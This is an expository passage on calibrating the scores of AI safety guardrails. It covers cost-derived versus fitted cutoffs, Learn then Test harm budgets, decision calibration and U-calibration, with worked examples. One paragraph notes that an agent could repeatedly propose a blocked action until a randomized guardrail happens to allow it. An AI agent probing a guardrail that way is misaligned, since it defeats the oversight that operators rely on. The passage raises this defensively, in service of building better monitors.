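If the scores are well calibrated, the operator can calculate the cutoff from the costs without fitting anything. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) compares cutoffs derived from costs with fitted ones. Models had to identify what a user was asking for in a short request, choosing from five possible answers and assigning a probability to each. A gate accepted the answer if the model's confidence was high enough and otherwise passed the request to a person. The errors are wrong answers rather than harms, but the costs have the same form as those of blocking actions. A review costs 1 whatever the model would have answered, and a wrong action costs 10 or 100, so the gate should defer when the probability of error is at least 1/10 or 1/100, respectively.

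Brom used 1,000 requests to fit the cutoffs and another 1,000 to measure their costs. At a cost ratio of 10:1, fitting the cutoff instead of deriving it from the costs helped very little for Jev, a commercial model with fairly good calibration. It reduced the cost per request from 0.248 to 0.234.

Poor calibration made the derived cutoff much worse. A version of the open model Laya not trained on this task cost 0.99 per request at 10:1, almost as much as passing every request to a person, which costs 1. Temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's probabilities using a single fitted number, reduced the cost to 0.79. At 100:1, the cost was 3.04 before scaling and 1.28 after, so even the scaled model was worse than having a person review every request.

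For a version of Laya trained on the task, however, the derived cutoff was better at 100:1, with an average cost of 0.59 per request compared with 0.90 for the fitted cutoff. At this ratio, the best cutoff on the fitting sample depends on where a few confident errors happen to fall. One more accepted error among the 1,000 test requests adds 0.1 to the average cost, so the difference amounts to about three errors. This is weak evidence that derived cutoffs are better in general, but it shows how unreliable the fitted one was.

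The 100:1 ratio matters most for guardrails against serious harm, since it corresponds to a threshold of 0.01. Lower thresholds would leave even fewer errors near the cutoff, but recalibration also has to estimate the curve from those few errors. For another version of Laya, temperature scaling raised the cost at 100:1 from 0.83 to 1.01 because the gate accepted five errors instead of one. Temperature scaling adjusts all the probabilities with a single number, which may not correct the most extreme ones even if it corrects them on average.

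### A budget for harm among allowed actions

An operator may want a guarantee about outcomes rather than the lowest expected loss, for example that at most a fraction α of allowed actions will cause harm. Setting α equal to the threshold t can be a serious mistake, because α limits the average rate of harm across allowed actions, while t applies to each action's score.

In the four-level example, only 0.377% of actions would cause harm if the guardrail allowed everything. A budget of 1% would permit this, including the 1,000 actions in level D with a 20% chance of harm, because the many safe actions in level A keep the average low. To get the best single cutoff, the operator would need a budget above about 0.18% and below 0.377%, and finding that range requires knowing the true rates.

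Once the operator has chosen a harm budget α, the simplest method is the point rule, which uses the highest cutoff at which the harm rate among allowed actions in a sample is at most α. The sample often only just meets the budget at this cutoff, so if it happened to contain slightly less harm than is typical, the true rate is over budget. Brom argues informally that the true rate will therefore be within budget only about half the time.

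*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that accounts for chance variation in the sample and can be applied to a guardrail.

1. Before looking at the sample, the engineer lists candidate cutoffs, from the one that allows the fewest actions to the one that allows the most, and chooses δ, the acceptable chance of certifying a cutoff that exceeds the budget.
2. For each candidate in turn, the engineer counts the sample actions it would allow, N, and how many of these caused harm, K.
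3. The engineer calculates the probability of seeing K or fewer harms among N actions if the true rate were exactly α. This is the p-value.
4. If the p-value is at most δ, the engineer certifies the candidate and tests the next one. At the first failure, testing stops.
5. The guardrail uses the certified cutoff that allows the most actions. If no candidate passes, it blocks everything.

Testing many cutoffs would normally make it more likely that one exceeding the budget passes by luck. Stopping at the first failure prevents this, because the procedure can certify a cutoff that exceeds the budget only if the first such cutoff on the list passes its test, and the probability of that is at most δ.

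Suppose the budget is 1%, δ is 5%, and a candidate cutoff would allow 1,000 actions from the sample. The point rule accepts the cutoff with up to 10 harms. Learn then Test accepts it with at most 4, because 4 harms give a p-value of 0.029 and 5 give 0.066. If the true harm rate were 1.3%, the cutoff would pass the point rule in about a quarter of samples, but Learn then Test in fewer than 1 in 200.

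The method also works for other losses between 0 and 1, so an engineer could test the average loss directly, counting a harm as 1 and a block as t. A certificate at level t would then show that the guardrail does no worse than blocking everything. The engineer wouldn't need to translate the losses into a budget.

### How often the promises held

Brom tested both rules in 190 evaluations covering different models, languages, subjects and accuracy targets. In each evaluation, Brom treated the available cases as the whole population, drew thousands of samples from it, used each sample to choose a cutoff, and checked the accepted answers in the whole population. A rule failed an evaluation if it missed its target in clearly more than 5% of samples.

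The point rule failed to meet its guarantee in 147 evaluations, while Learn then Test met its guarantee in all of them. On average, the point rule missed its target in 29% to 48% of samples, depending on the type of model, compared with 1.0% to 1.7% for Learn then Test. Learn then Test also deferred more often. The average number of answers accepted per 1,000 fell from 737 to 652 for versions of Laya trained on the task, and from 277 to 89 for untrained versions.

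Brom also tested a more permissive rule. It accepts any cutoff at which a Bayesian lower bound on the accuracy of accepted answers meets the target, and it keeps testing cutoffs after one fails. It accepted more answers on average than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and did not average fewer in any. The rule has no formal guarantee, and it clearly failed to control accuracy as intended in one evaluation.

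*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studied decisions much closer to a guardrail's. Four of its six datasets cover harmful prompts, attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions, and unsafe behaviour by agents. The other two cover filtering documents, where the error is discarding a relevant document. Messoudi and Mansar tested 47 combinations of model and dataset at six budgets from 5% to 50%, or 282 settings in total. For Learn then Test, they set δ to 10%.

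One of their methods simply set the cutoff equal to the budget. To show when this works, they split the harm rate into two parts:

harm rate among allowed actions = their average score + their average value of c(s) − s.

Under full calibration, the second part is zero. Every allowed score is below the budget, so the harm rate is also below it. If the scores are too low on average, the second part is positive and the harm rate can exceed the budget.

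| How the cutoff was set | Settings with a measurable rate | Over budget on test data | Average excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the budget | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 |
| Fitted to meet the budget on the sample | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 |

Fitting the cutoff to the sample exceeded the budget more often than trusting the scores did, but by much less on average. The worst errors came from trusting poor scores. On one dataset of harmful prompts with a budget of 15%, 60.9% of the prompts that one model's cutoff allowed were harmful. Scores can also be too high, which makes the cutoff block harmless prompts. On another dataset with the same budget, setting the cutoff equal to the budget allowed only 68.7% of the harmless prompts for Jev. Learn then Test raised this to 96.8%, and 12.8% of the prompts it allowed were harmful.

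Learn then Test could not certify any cutoff in 129 of the 282 settings, and in 37 of the 47 at the 5% budget, partly because it needs a lot of data. Even with no harms in the sample, certifying a budget α requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) allowed actions. With a δ of 5%, that is 299 actions for a budget of 1% and 2,995 for a budget of 0.1%. In this study, between 44% and 67% of the test cases belonged to the class that the guardrail or filter was supposed to catch. A guardrail against rare, serious harms would need a much lower budget than any used here.

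These counts also assume that the cases are independent. An agent may issue hundreds of nearly identical commands during one task, and together they provide little more evidence about the risk than one of them would. *ThinkJev* (2026) describes a version of Learn then Test for a similar problem with questions generated from the same template, which counts groups of related cases instead of individual ones.

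The guarantee also requires future cases to come from the same distribution as the sample. When Brom applied cutoffs to new requests from the same dataset, the accuracy of one trained version of Laya fell from 97.5% to 96.5%. That drop was enough for Learn then Test to miss its guaranteed 99% accuracy among accepted answers in 30% of samples. Typing errors caused more failures. With cutoffs fitted to clean text, the trained Laya model missed a guaranteed 95% accuracy in 11 of 12 tests with typing errors, usually in nearly every sample. Recalibration has the same weakness, because its curve is also estimated from past cases.

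## Decision calibration for the choice between allowing and blocking

A fitted cutoff can produce good decisions even if the operator doesn't know how much harm to expect from the allowed actions. Decision calibration covers both the decisions and their expected loss, and it is a weaker requirement than full calibration. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim et al., 2021) introduced it with the example of a company that sells hospitals a model for diagnosing skin diseases from images. The hospitals offer different treatments, so they have different loss functions, which the company doesn't know. Each hospital wants to know whether it should act as if the model's probabilities were right, and how much loss to expect if it does.

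### The definition and its two guarantees

Each decision problem in a set has its own table of losses. The table implies a decision rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss according to the predicted probabilities. The simulated loss is the average loss of following a rule if the predicted probabilities are true, so a hospital can calculate it without seeing any outcomes. The true loss is the average loss based on what actually happens to the patients.

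A predictor is decision calibrated for the set if

simulated loss of rule δ under loss table ℓ = true loss of rule δ under loss table ℓ

for every rule δ and every table ℓ in the set. This includes pairs in which the rule comes from one hospital's losses and the table from another's.

Zhao and colleagues derive two guarantees. The first is accurate loss estimation: a hospital that follows its own rule will have the average loss it calculated in advance. This is valuable because many outcomes become known late or never, for example when a hospital can't follow up all its patients. The second guarantee is that no hospital can do better by following the rule of another hospital in the set. The proof takes one line:

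true loss of own rule = simulated loss of own rule ≤ simulated loss of other rule = true loss of other rule.

The equalities are the definition. The inequality holds because a hospital's own rule has the lowest simulated loss by construction.

Both guarantees are about averages. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital can't use them to promise any single patient a low expected loss.

### The condition at one threshold

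For a guardrail with one threshold t, count a harm as a loss of 1 and a block as a loss of t. The simulated loss is then the sum of the allowed actions' scores, plus t for each block. The true loss is the number of harms from allowed actions, plus t for each block. The charge for blocks is the same in both, so the two totals agree exactly when

average score of allowed actions = fraction of allowed actions that cause harm.

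This puts no constraint on the scores of blocked actions. But an operator who wants to know whether the blocks are worthwhile has to compare their cost with the harm they prevent, and that requires a second condition:

average score of blocked actions = fraction of blocked actions that would have caused harm.

Together these make up the two-sided condition. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the definition of decision calibration for a single problem. It also follows from the original definition if the rule stays fixed at t but the loss table can be any table for two choices. Checking a single total isn't always enough, because errors on the two sides can cancel if wrongly blocking a safe action adds its own loss, as in the accounting with L and c.

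The first benefit is an accurate forecast of the remaining harm. As under full calibration, the scores of the allowed actions add up to the expected number of harms. In the four-level example, the forecast is 90 harms from level A and 48 from level B, or 138 in total.

Under the condition, the operator also can't gain by reversing the decision for all the allowed actions or for all the blocked ones. The allowed actions all have scores below t, so their average score is below t, and by the condition so is the fraction of them that cause harm. Blocking them all would therefore be worse than allowing them. By the same argument, allowing all the blocked actions would be no better than blocking them. So the guardrail does at least as well as blocking everything or allowing everything.

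Zhao and colleagues prove a result that shows how far this guarantee extends. Suppose an engineer replaces every allowed score with the average allowed score, and every blocked score with the average blocked score. If the original guardrail meets the two-sided condition, the new one is fully calibrated and makes the same decisions. For this one decision, a decision-calibrated guardrail is therefore as good as a fully calibrated guardrail with only two scores. It may have many more scores, but the condition doesn't ensure that it uses the differences between them well.

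### Correct totals and wrong decisions

Keep the four levels and their scores, with t = 0.01, but change the true rates as follows.

| Level | Actions | Score | True rate | Harms expected from scores | Actual harms if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 90 | 54 | allow |
| B | 6,000 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 48 | 84 | allow |
| C | 3,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 60 | 60 | block |
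| D | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 500 | block |

The scores of the allowed actions add up to 138 harms, which is how many these actions cause. The scores of the blocked actions also match the 560 harms they would cause. The two-sided condition holds exactly, yet the guardrail should block level B. Allowing B causes 84 harms, while blocking it would be as bad as 60, so the regret is 24 harms. The totals still match because A's scores are too high by 36 harms and B's are too low by 36.

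Reversing all the allow decisions or all the block decisions wouldn't help. Blocking all 96,000 allowed actions would be as bad as 960 harms. The operator could do better only by treating A and B differently, as a more cautious operator with a threshold of 0.005 would. That operator's rule would reduce the total loss from 178 harms to 154.

The second guarantee would rule out such a gain if the guardrail were decision calibrated for both operators. The guardrail doesn't meet that condition, because at a threshold of 0.005 it would allow only level A, whose scores add up to 90 harms when the actual number is 54. The guarantee covers only the rules in the chosen set, and a set with one threshold contains only one rule.

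*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of how to define and measure calibration, describes a stricter standard for a fixed decision. Its calibration fixed decision loss is the most a decision maker could gain by changing the response to each score. With one threshold, this loss is the regret from miscalibration, which here is 24 harms per 100,000 actions. It is zero exactly when the sign condition holds, meaning that every score is on the same side of t as its true rate.

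Conversely, every decision can be right while the harm forecast is wrong. Suppose A's true rate is 0.003 and the other three levels have true rates equal to their scores. All four rates are on the correct side of 0.01, so no other use of the scores would reduce the loss. But the allowed actions cause 270 + 48 = 318 harms, 2.3 times the 138 the operator expected.

Neither requirement implies the other. An operator who must decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable, or set aside money to pay for it, needs both the sign condition and scores that are right on average for allowed actions.

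### Decision calibration at every threshold

Adding the threshold of 0.005 exposed the error in level A. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, adding every threshold exposes every error, so exact decision calibration at all thresholds is the same as full calibration.

To prove this, list the guardrail's scores in increasing order, s₁ < s₂ < … < sₖ, and let wᵢ be the share of actions with score sᵢ.

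1. Choose a threshold above s₁ and no higher than s₂. The guardrail allows only the actions scored s₁, so the condition on allowed actions gives w₁(c(s₁) − s₁) = 0. Therefore c(s₁) = s₁.
2. Raise the threshold above s₂ but no higher than s₃. The condition is now w₁(c(s₁) − s₁) + w₂(c(s₂) − s₂) = 0. The first term is zero from step 1, so c(s₂) = s₂.
3. Continue up the list. For the highest score, set the threshold to sₖ and use the condition on blocked actions.

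Conversely, full calibration makes the scores right on average within each group of equal scores, and therefore on both sides of any threshold. For continuous scores, Zhao and colleagues replace these steps with a lemma showing that if the errors above every cutoff average to zero, the average error at each score is also zero, except perhaps on a set of scores with zero probability.

Gopalan and Hu describe a general form that covers all these conditions. For each weight function w in a chosen set, they average w(s)(y − s), where y is 1 if harm follows and 0 if not, and then take the largest absolute value across the set. The two-sided condition uses two weight functions, one equal to 1 for allowed actions and 0 for blocked ones, and the other the reverse. If the set contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the result is the ECE. In the table above, the average is zero when A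 and B have the same weight. With a weight of −1 on A and 1 on B, it is 72 harms per 100,000 actions, or 0.00072, which is the guardrail's ECE.

The conditions are equivalent only when they hold exactly. In practice an engineer has to accept small errors, and errors at neighbouring scores can nearly cancel at every cutoff while the ECE stays large. The largest error over all cutoffs is a separate measure called the cutoff calibration error.

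Zhao and colleagues present decision calibration as taking far less data to check than full calibration, which is true when there are many possible outcomes. A predictor of C outcomes gives a list of C probabilities, and full calibration has to hold separately for every list it can give. If the probabilities are multiples of 0.1, there are 11 possible predictions for a yes-or-no harm but 92,378 for ten mutually exclusive outcomes. The data needed to check full calibration can therefore grow exponentially with C. Zhao and colleagues prove that the data needed to check decision calibration for every loss table with K choices grows only polynomially with K and C.

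For a guardrail against one yes-or-no harm, decision calibration is easier to check than full calibration only if the threshold is fixed. The engineer then has to check two averages instead of one for each score. If the guardrail has to serve every threshold, decision calibration requires full calibration.

Restricting the possible decisions can also reduce how much calibration is needed. According to Zhao and colleagues, a decision maker who either accepts a model's most likely answer or declines to answer at a fixed loss needs only the probability of that top answer to be calibrated. Brom's gate, which accepted a model's answer or passed the request to a person, had losses of this form.

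*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), which is about weather forecasts, describes another case where a decision needs less calibration. If one choice is better for every outcome in some range, the probabilities within that range don't need to be calibrated. For example, someone deciding whether to protect plants from frost needs a good estimate of the chance of frost, but doesn't need to know how likely 15 degrees is compared with 25. This doesn't help a guardrail when harm is yes-or-no. Allowing is better if the action is harmless and blocking is better if it isn't, so the decision depends on the probability of harm, which is the only probability being estimated.

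### Correcting the scores at one threshold

Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm that makes a predictor decision calibrated. The general version searches in each round for the division of the predictions into K regions that gives the largest errors. With a single threshold, the division is already known, so the procedure is simple and needs no search.

1. Take a sample of actions with known outcomes and divide it into those scored below t and those scored at or above t.
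2. On each side, subtract the average score from the fraction of actions that cause harm.
3. Add the difference to every score on that side, replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.
4. If some scores have crossed t, the averages have changed, so repeat until both differences are small enough.

The original four-level example, in which both B and C were on the wrong side, takes two rounds.

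| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Original score | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| After round 1 | 0.00125 | 0.00825 | 0 | 0.41375 |
| After round 2 | 0.00140 | 0.00840 | 0.00015 | 0.2 |

In round 1, the allowed actions cause 162 harms, compared with 138 expected from their scores, so their scores rise by 24/96,000 = 0.00025. The blocked actions would cause 215 harms, compared with 560 expected, so their scores fall by 345/4,000 = 0.08625. C's score would fall below zero, so it is set to 0, and the guardrail now allows C. In round 2, A, B and C are allowed, with 177 harms compared with 162 expected, and only D is blocked. After another shift on each side, no score crosses t, and the average score on each side equals its harm rate.

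The regret has fallen from 27 harms to 12 because the guardrail now correctly allows C, but it still wrongly allows B. The totals are correct, but the procedure has made A's score, which was exactly right at the start, 40% too high. C now has a lower score than A, although C is five times as dangerous.

The procedure must eventually stop. Shifting a side's scores by their average error reduces the average squared error by that side's share of the actions times the square of the shift, and limiting scores to between 0 and 1 can only reduce it further. Let ε be the tolerance for the total error, which is the sum of the absolute value of each side's average error, weighted by its share of the actions. Each round that starts above the tolerance reduces the average squared error by more than ε². Since that error is at most 1 at the start, there are fewer than 1/ε² such rounds. For K choices, Zhao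 and colleagues' bound is proportional to K/ε².

The tolerance has to be very small when harm is rare. At ε = 0.001, a guardrail could pass even if the scores of its allowed actions added up to 138 harms per 100,000 actions and the actual number was 238.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm improved loss estimates more than it improved decisions. They used HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images in seven categories, and a neural network that was about 90% accurate. In their illustration, a hospital chooses whether to treat. Before recalibration, its true loss was generally much higher than it would have expected, and afterward the two almost matched. They then tested 500 random loss tables with three choices. After about five rounds of the algorithm, the gap between expected and true losses was smaller than with Dirichlet calibration, a standard method. The average loss from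 the decisions fell only slightly.

The same test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, used 40,000 images to recalibrate and 10,000 to test. The gap still shrank with all 1,000 categories, but by less, and the algorithm needed more rounds and was more prone to overfitting. Dirichlet calibration got much worse as the number of categories grew.

### When trusting the scores is the best policy

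Kiyani and colleagues show that an operator who knows only that the two-sided condition holds can't improve the worst case by hedging, for example by also blocking actions scored just below the threshold. They judge each policy by the calibration curve that is worst for it, among those consistent with what the operator knows. Under decision calibration, the policy whose worst case is least bad is to act as if the scores were correct.

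The four-level scores show why. Trusting them always gives a loss of 178, because the allowed actions cause 138 harms under any curve that satisfies the condition, and the 4,000 blocks count as much as 40 harms. The curve on which the scores are exactly right always satisfies the condition. Under that curve no policy has a loss below 178, so no other policy can guarantee a lower loss than trusting the scores. A policy that also blocks level B, for example, has a loss of 190 under that curve.

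If the true rates are those in the table where B should be blocked, hedging would reduce the loss to 154. But the operator would need to know more than the two averages to distinguish that case from the one in which B's score is correct. "Optimal" here means optimal in the worst case, and a policy with a higher worst-case loss can still be better in practice.

Earlier work showed that with a decision-calibrated predictor, an operator gains nothing by changing the response to a whole group of predictions that lead to the same choice. Kiyani and colleagues compare trusting the scores with every policy based on them, including those that treat each score differently. Their result also holds if the scores satisfy further calibration conditions, and it holds for several operators at once if the two-sided condition holds at each of their thresholds.

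With weaker guarantees, trusting the scores may not be the best policy even in this sense. Suppose the operator knows only that the scores are right on average over all actions. The four-level scores add up to 698 harms per 100,000 actions, an average of about 0.007, which is below the threshold. The policy with the lowest worst-case loss is then to ignore the scores and allow everything, including the actions scored 0.5. Allowing everything leads to 698 harms under any curve with this average. Blocking C and D could lead to a loss of 738, because all the harm might come from A and B.

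Kiyani and colleagues show that if the scores are instead right on average within each of several bins, the operator should compare each bin's average score with the threshold. A bin containing B and C has an average score of 108/9,000 = 0.012, so the operator should block both levels, even though B's own score is 0.008. The two-sided condition works better than arbitrary bins because its two bins meet at the threshold.

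If the condition is slightly violated, so that the total harm from allowed actions differs from the total of their scores by at most ε per action, trusting the scores adds at most ε to the loss in the worst case. The scores could still be exactly right, in which case no other policy does better than trusting them, so no other policy can have a worst case more than ε better.

Kiyani and colleagues tested a weaker guarantee than decision calibration. It requires errors to average to zero when each is multiplied by its prediction, which tends to happen when a network with a linear last layer is trained to minimise squared error. They trained small neural networks to predict daily bicycle rentals and California house values. For each dataset, they worked out the policy with the best worst case under this guarantee and compared it with trusting the predictions. Each decision had three options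 for how much to provide or invest.

| Average payoff | Rentals: trusting | Rentals: robust policy | Housing: trusting | Housing: robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the robust policy | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst case for trusting | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

On ordinary data, the robust policy reduced the payoff by about 2% for rentals and 4% for housing. In the worst case for a policy that trusts the predictions, the robust policy increased the payoff by about 5% for rentals and 7% for housing. The researchers constructed the worst cases by altering the outcomes within the limits of the guarantee, so the results don't show how often such cases occur. But they suggest that an operator who can't make a predictor decision calibrated can get some protection by giving up a small part of the payoff.

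### Many kinds of harm and a hard threshold

Checking the two-sided condition is much harder if the guardrail predicts many quantities at once and the engineer doesn't know how the operator will weigh them. For example, the guardrail might predict the damage an action would do to each of d systems. Each set of weights gives a different boundary between allowed and blocked actions, and decision calibration has to hold for every one of these boundaries.

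Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, prove that the number of samples needed for this check grows at least as fast as √d, even with only two choices. Their proof uses d different predictions, each missing the true outcome by ε, either upwards or downwards in the same coordinate. In one case the direction is random each time, so the errors average to zero, while in the other each prediction always misses in its own fixed direction.

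A sample in which no prediction appears twice looks the same in both worlds, and repeats are unlikely until the sample size is around √d. Yet the second world can violate decision calibration badly, because with this many dimensions some set of weights places the boundary between all the predictions that are too high and all those that are too low.

This isn't an obstacle for a guardrail that predicts a single yes-or-no harm, because d is then 1. It matters for losses that are not simple weighted sums, such as those of an operator who is especially averse to very large damage. A standard way to handle these losses is to predict many functions of the outcome instead of the outcome itself, which can make d very large or infinite.

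The difficulty comes from the hard threshold, since a tiny change in the weights can move a prediction from one side to the other. Tang and colleagues therefore replace it with a smoothed rule that chooses at random and favours the option with the lower expected loss. For the guardrail, this becomes

probability of blocking = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s − t))).

The larger β is, the closer the smoothed rule comes to a hard threshold. Under this rule, a number of samples that doesn't depend on d is enough to check decision calibration. Tang and colleagues also give a correction algorithm that works with a number of samples independent of d and doesn't increase the squared error.

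In exchange, the rule sometimes makes the choice with the larger loss. With two choices, Tang and colleagues bound the extra loss at (ln 2 + 1)/β, or about 1.7/β per action. When t is low, β has to be very large. With β = 100 and t = 0.01, the guardrail would block about 29% of the actions scored 0.001. If the four-level scores were correct, those blocks alone would add a loss of 234 harms to the 178 from a hard threshold. Raising β to 1,700 would reduce the total extra loss to less than one harm. But the sample size in their theorem grows with the fourth power of β, so it would be more than 80,000 times as large.

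Random decisions also create a problem specific to guardrails, because an agent could keep proposing a blocked action until the guardrail happened to allow it. To prevent this, the guardrail would have to store its first decision and apply it to slightly altered versions of the action.

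## Guarantees when the threshold is unknown or changes

Guardrail developers often don't know which threshold their guardrail will use. A company may sell the same guardrail to a bank and a games studio, which lose different amounts from a harmful command and from a needless block. Even for one customer, thresholds can differ between actions, as with the scratch file and the customer database, and managers can change them. As Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out, engineers may have to evaluate a model before anyone knows what losses its errors will cause in use.

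A guardrail's builders and users are often different people. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) discusses a similar split in Wisconsin's public schools, where a system estimates each student's chance of graduating on time and the education department then decides which students count as high, medium or low risk. The paper too finds that, for yes-or-no outcomes, decision calibration for a suitable set of losses is the same as full calibration. No real guardrail is fully calibrated, so its builders need a way to measure how much loss its errors could cause an operator whose threshold they don't know.

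### Scoring rules as mixtures of thresholds

Engineers usually rate a predictor with a scoring rule, which computes a penalty from each score s and outcome y. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is p can expect the lowest penalty by reporting p. Squared error, (y − s)², whose average is the Brier score, is proper, but absolute error is not. If the probability of harm is 0.3, the expected absolute error is 0.3(1 − s) + 0.7s = 0.3 + 0.4s, which is lower when the forecaster reports 0 than when they report 0.3.

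The loss from a threshold decision is also a proper scoring rule, because it depends only on the score and the outcome, and acting on the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. In *U-Calibration* (2023), Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues prove that the same holds for any decision problem. Conversely, they prove that for yes-or-no outcomes, every bounded proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of threshold losses, apart from an amount that doesn't affect comparisons between predictors.

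Squared error shows how the mixture works. Suppose that blocking a safe action costs t, allowing a harmful one costs 1 − t, and correct decisions cost nothing. The threshold is then t/(t + 1 − t) = t. An action with score s is blocked at every threshold up to s and allowed at every threshold above it. Adding up the costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

safe action: ∫₀ˢ t dt = s²/2

harmful action: ∫ₛ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − s)²/2.

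For an operator whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average cost of mistakes is half the squared error, whether or not harm occurs. The Brier score is therefore twice that average cost. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues interpret the Brier score this way too.

Other scoring rules weight the thresholds differently. Let G(p) be the expected penalty for reporting a true probability p. The weight on threshold t is −G″(t), the rate at which the slope of G falls at t. For squared error, G(p) = p(1 − p), so the weight is 2 at every threshold. For the logarithmic score, the weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is much higher near 0 and 1. This suits rare harms better, but a single harmful action given a probability of 0 makes the average penalty infinite.

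Thresholds below 0.02 make up 2% of the range that the Brier score covers, so a guardrail can have a good Brier score and still do badly at those thresholds. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which half of all events happen and a forecaster always predicts 0 or 1, correctly 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.2, better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. If the events are harms and t = 0.1, a guardrail using these forecasts allows half the actions, including a fifth of the harmful ones. Its average loss per action is 0.15, with 0.1 from harm and 0.05 from blocks. Blocking everything would reduce that loss to 0.1.

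The same thing can happen when harm is rare. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 actions are harmful. A guardrail scores 900 actions at 1, 800 of them harmful, and scores the rest at 0. It is wrong about 1,300 actions, so its Brier score is 0.013, a third lower than the 0.0196 from scoring every action at 0.02. But with t = 0.01, each block counts as 0.01 harms, so the 1,200 harmful actions it lets through and its 900 blocks add up to a loss of 1,209 harms. A guardrail that scored every action at 0.02 would block them all, for a loss of 1,000 harms.

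Using a different scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. For any bounded proper scoring rule, Kleinberg and colleagues construct forecasts that score as well under that rule as always predicting the base rate, but score worse under another rule. The shortfall per forecast stays fixed as the number of forecasts grows.

### U-calibration and the best fixed action

Kleinberg and colleagues define the U-calibration error as a user's largest regret over all decision problems with payoffs between −1 and 1, rather than the average regret. Regret is how much higher the user's payoff would have been from taking the best single action every time than from trusting the forecasts. The error can't be negative, because one of the problems has the same payoff whatever the user does, so its regret is zero.

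A guardrail's operator can compare it with two fixed policies, allowing every action and blocking every action. Let b be the base rate, the fraction of all actions that would cause harm. The average loss per action is b if everything is allowed and t if everything is blocked, so the benchmark is the smaller of b and t.

For a yes-or-no harm, checking the threshold problems is enough to cover every possible decision problem. Kleinberg and colleagues use V-shaped scoring rules, for which G(p) = −|p − v|, an upside-down V with its corner at v. The penalty is twice the guardrail's loss at threshold v, plus an amount that doesn't depend on the decision.

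They then show that the largest regret over the V-shaped rules is at least half the U-calibration error:

1. Every scoring rule with penalties between −1 and 1 is a mixture of V-shaped rules, apart from a straight-line term in G that has no effect on regret.
2. Because the penalties are bounded, the slope of G stays between −2 and 2, so it can fall by at most 4 in total. The slope of a V-shaped rule falls by 2 at its corner, so the weights in the mixture add up to at most 2.
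3. The regret under a mixture is the weighted sum of the regrets under its parts, so it is at most twice the largest of them.

The U-calibration error is therefore zero exactly when, at every threshold, the guardrail does at least as well as the better of allowing everything and blocking everything. This simplification depends on having only two outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that with four or more outcomes, no family of rules with a fixed number of parameters can play the same role. They also show that a predictor can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error.

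The regret at a given threshold is easy to calculate. If t is below b, the better fixed action is to block everything, and the guardrail differs from it only on the actions it allows. If t is above b, the better fixed action is to allow everything, and the guardrail differs only on the actions it blocks. This gives

for t ≤ b: regret = share allowed × (harm rate of allowed actions − t)

for t ≥ b: regret = share blocked × (t − harm rate of blocked actions).

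In the original four-level example, the base rate is 0.00377 and t is 0.01. Allowing everything would lead to 377 harms, while the guardrail's loss is 202, so it has no regret compared with either fixed action. The best use of its scores would reduce the loss to 175. The difference, equivalent to 27 harms, doesn't count as regret here because avoiding it would require treating levels B and C differently from what their scores indicate.

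This guardrail still has a positive U-calibration error because at other thresholds, those between 0.2 and 0.5, it does worse than allowing every action. It would block only level D, which has a score of 0.5 but a true rate of 0.2. With t = 0.5, those 1,000 blocks would be as bad as 500 harms but prevent only 200, so the total loss would be 677, compared with 377 from allowing everything.

### Calibration decision loss and the best use of the scores

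Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, compare the user's decisions with those the user could make after remapping the scores in any way, such as treating every 0.4 as if it were 0.2. This is a stronger alternative than one fixed action. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the most that a user could gain on average from remapping, in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. The best remapping replaces each score s with its true rate c(s). For one threshold, the gain is the regret from miscalibration, which is 27 harms in the original example.

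Hu and Wu give an example of how the two measures differ. Half of the scores are 0.4, with a true rate of 0.2, and half are 0.6, with a true rate of 0.8, so the base rate is 0.5. A guardrail with these scores has the following losses per action.

| Threshold t | Guardrail | Better fixed action | Best use of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.295 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.405 |

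At thresholds of 0.4 or less, the guardrail blocks everything, and at thresholds above 0.6, it allows everything. In both ranges, neither always blocking nor always allowing would do better. At thresholds in between, the guardrail allows the actions scored 0.4 and blocks those scored 0.6, which beats both. The U-calibration error is therefore zero. Hu and Wu prove the same for a more extreme case, where every safe action scores 1/4 and every harmful one scores 3/4.

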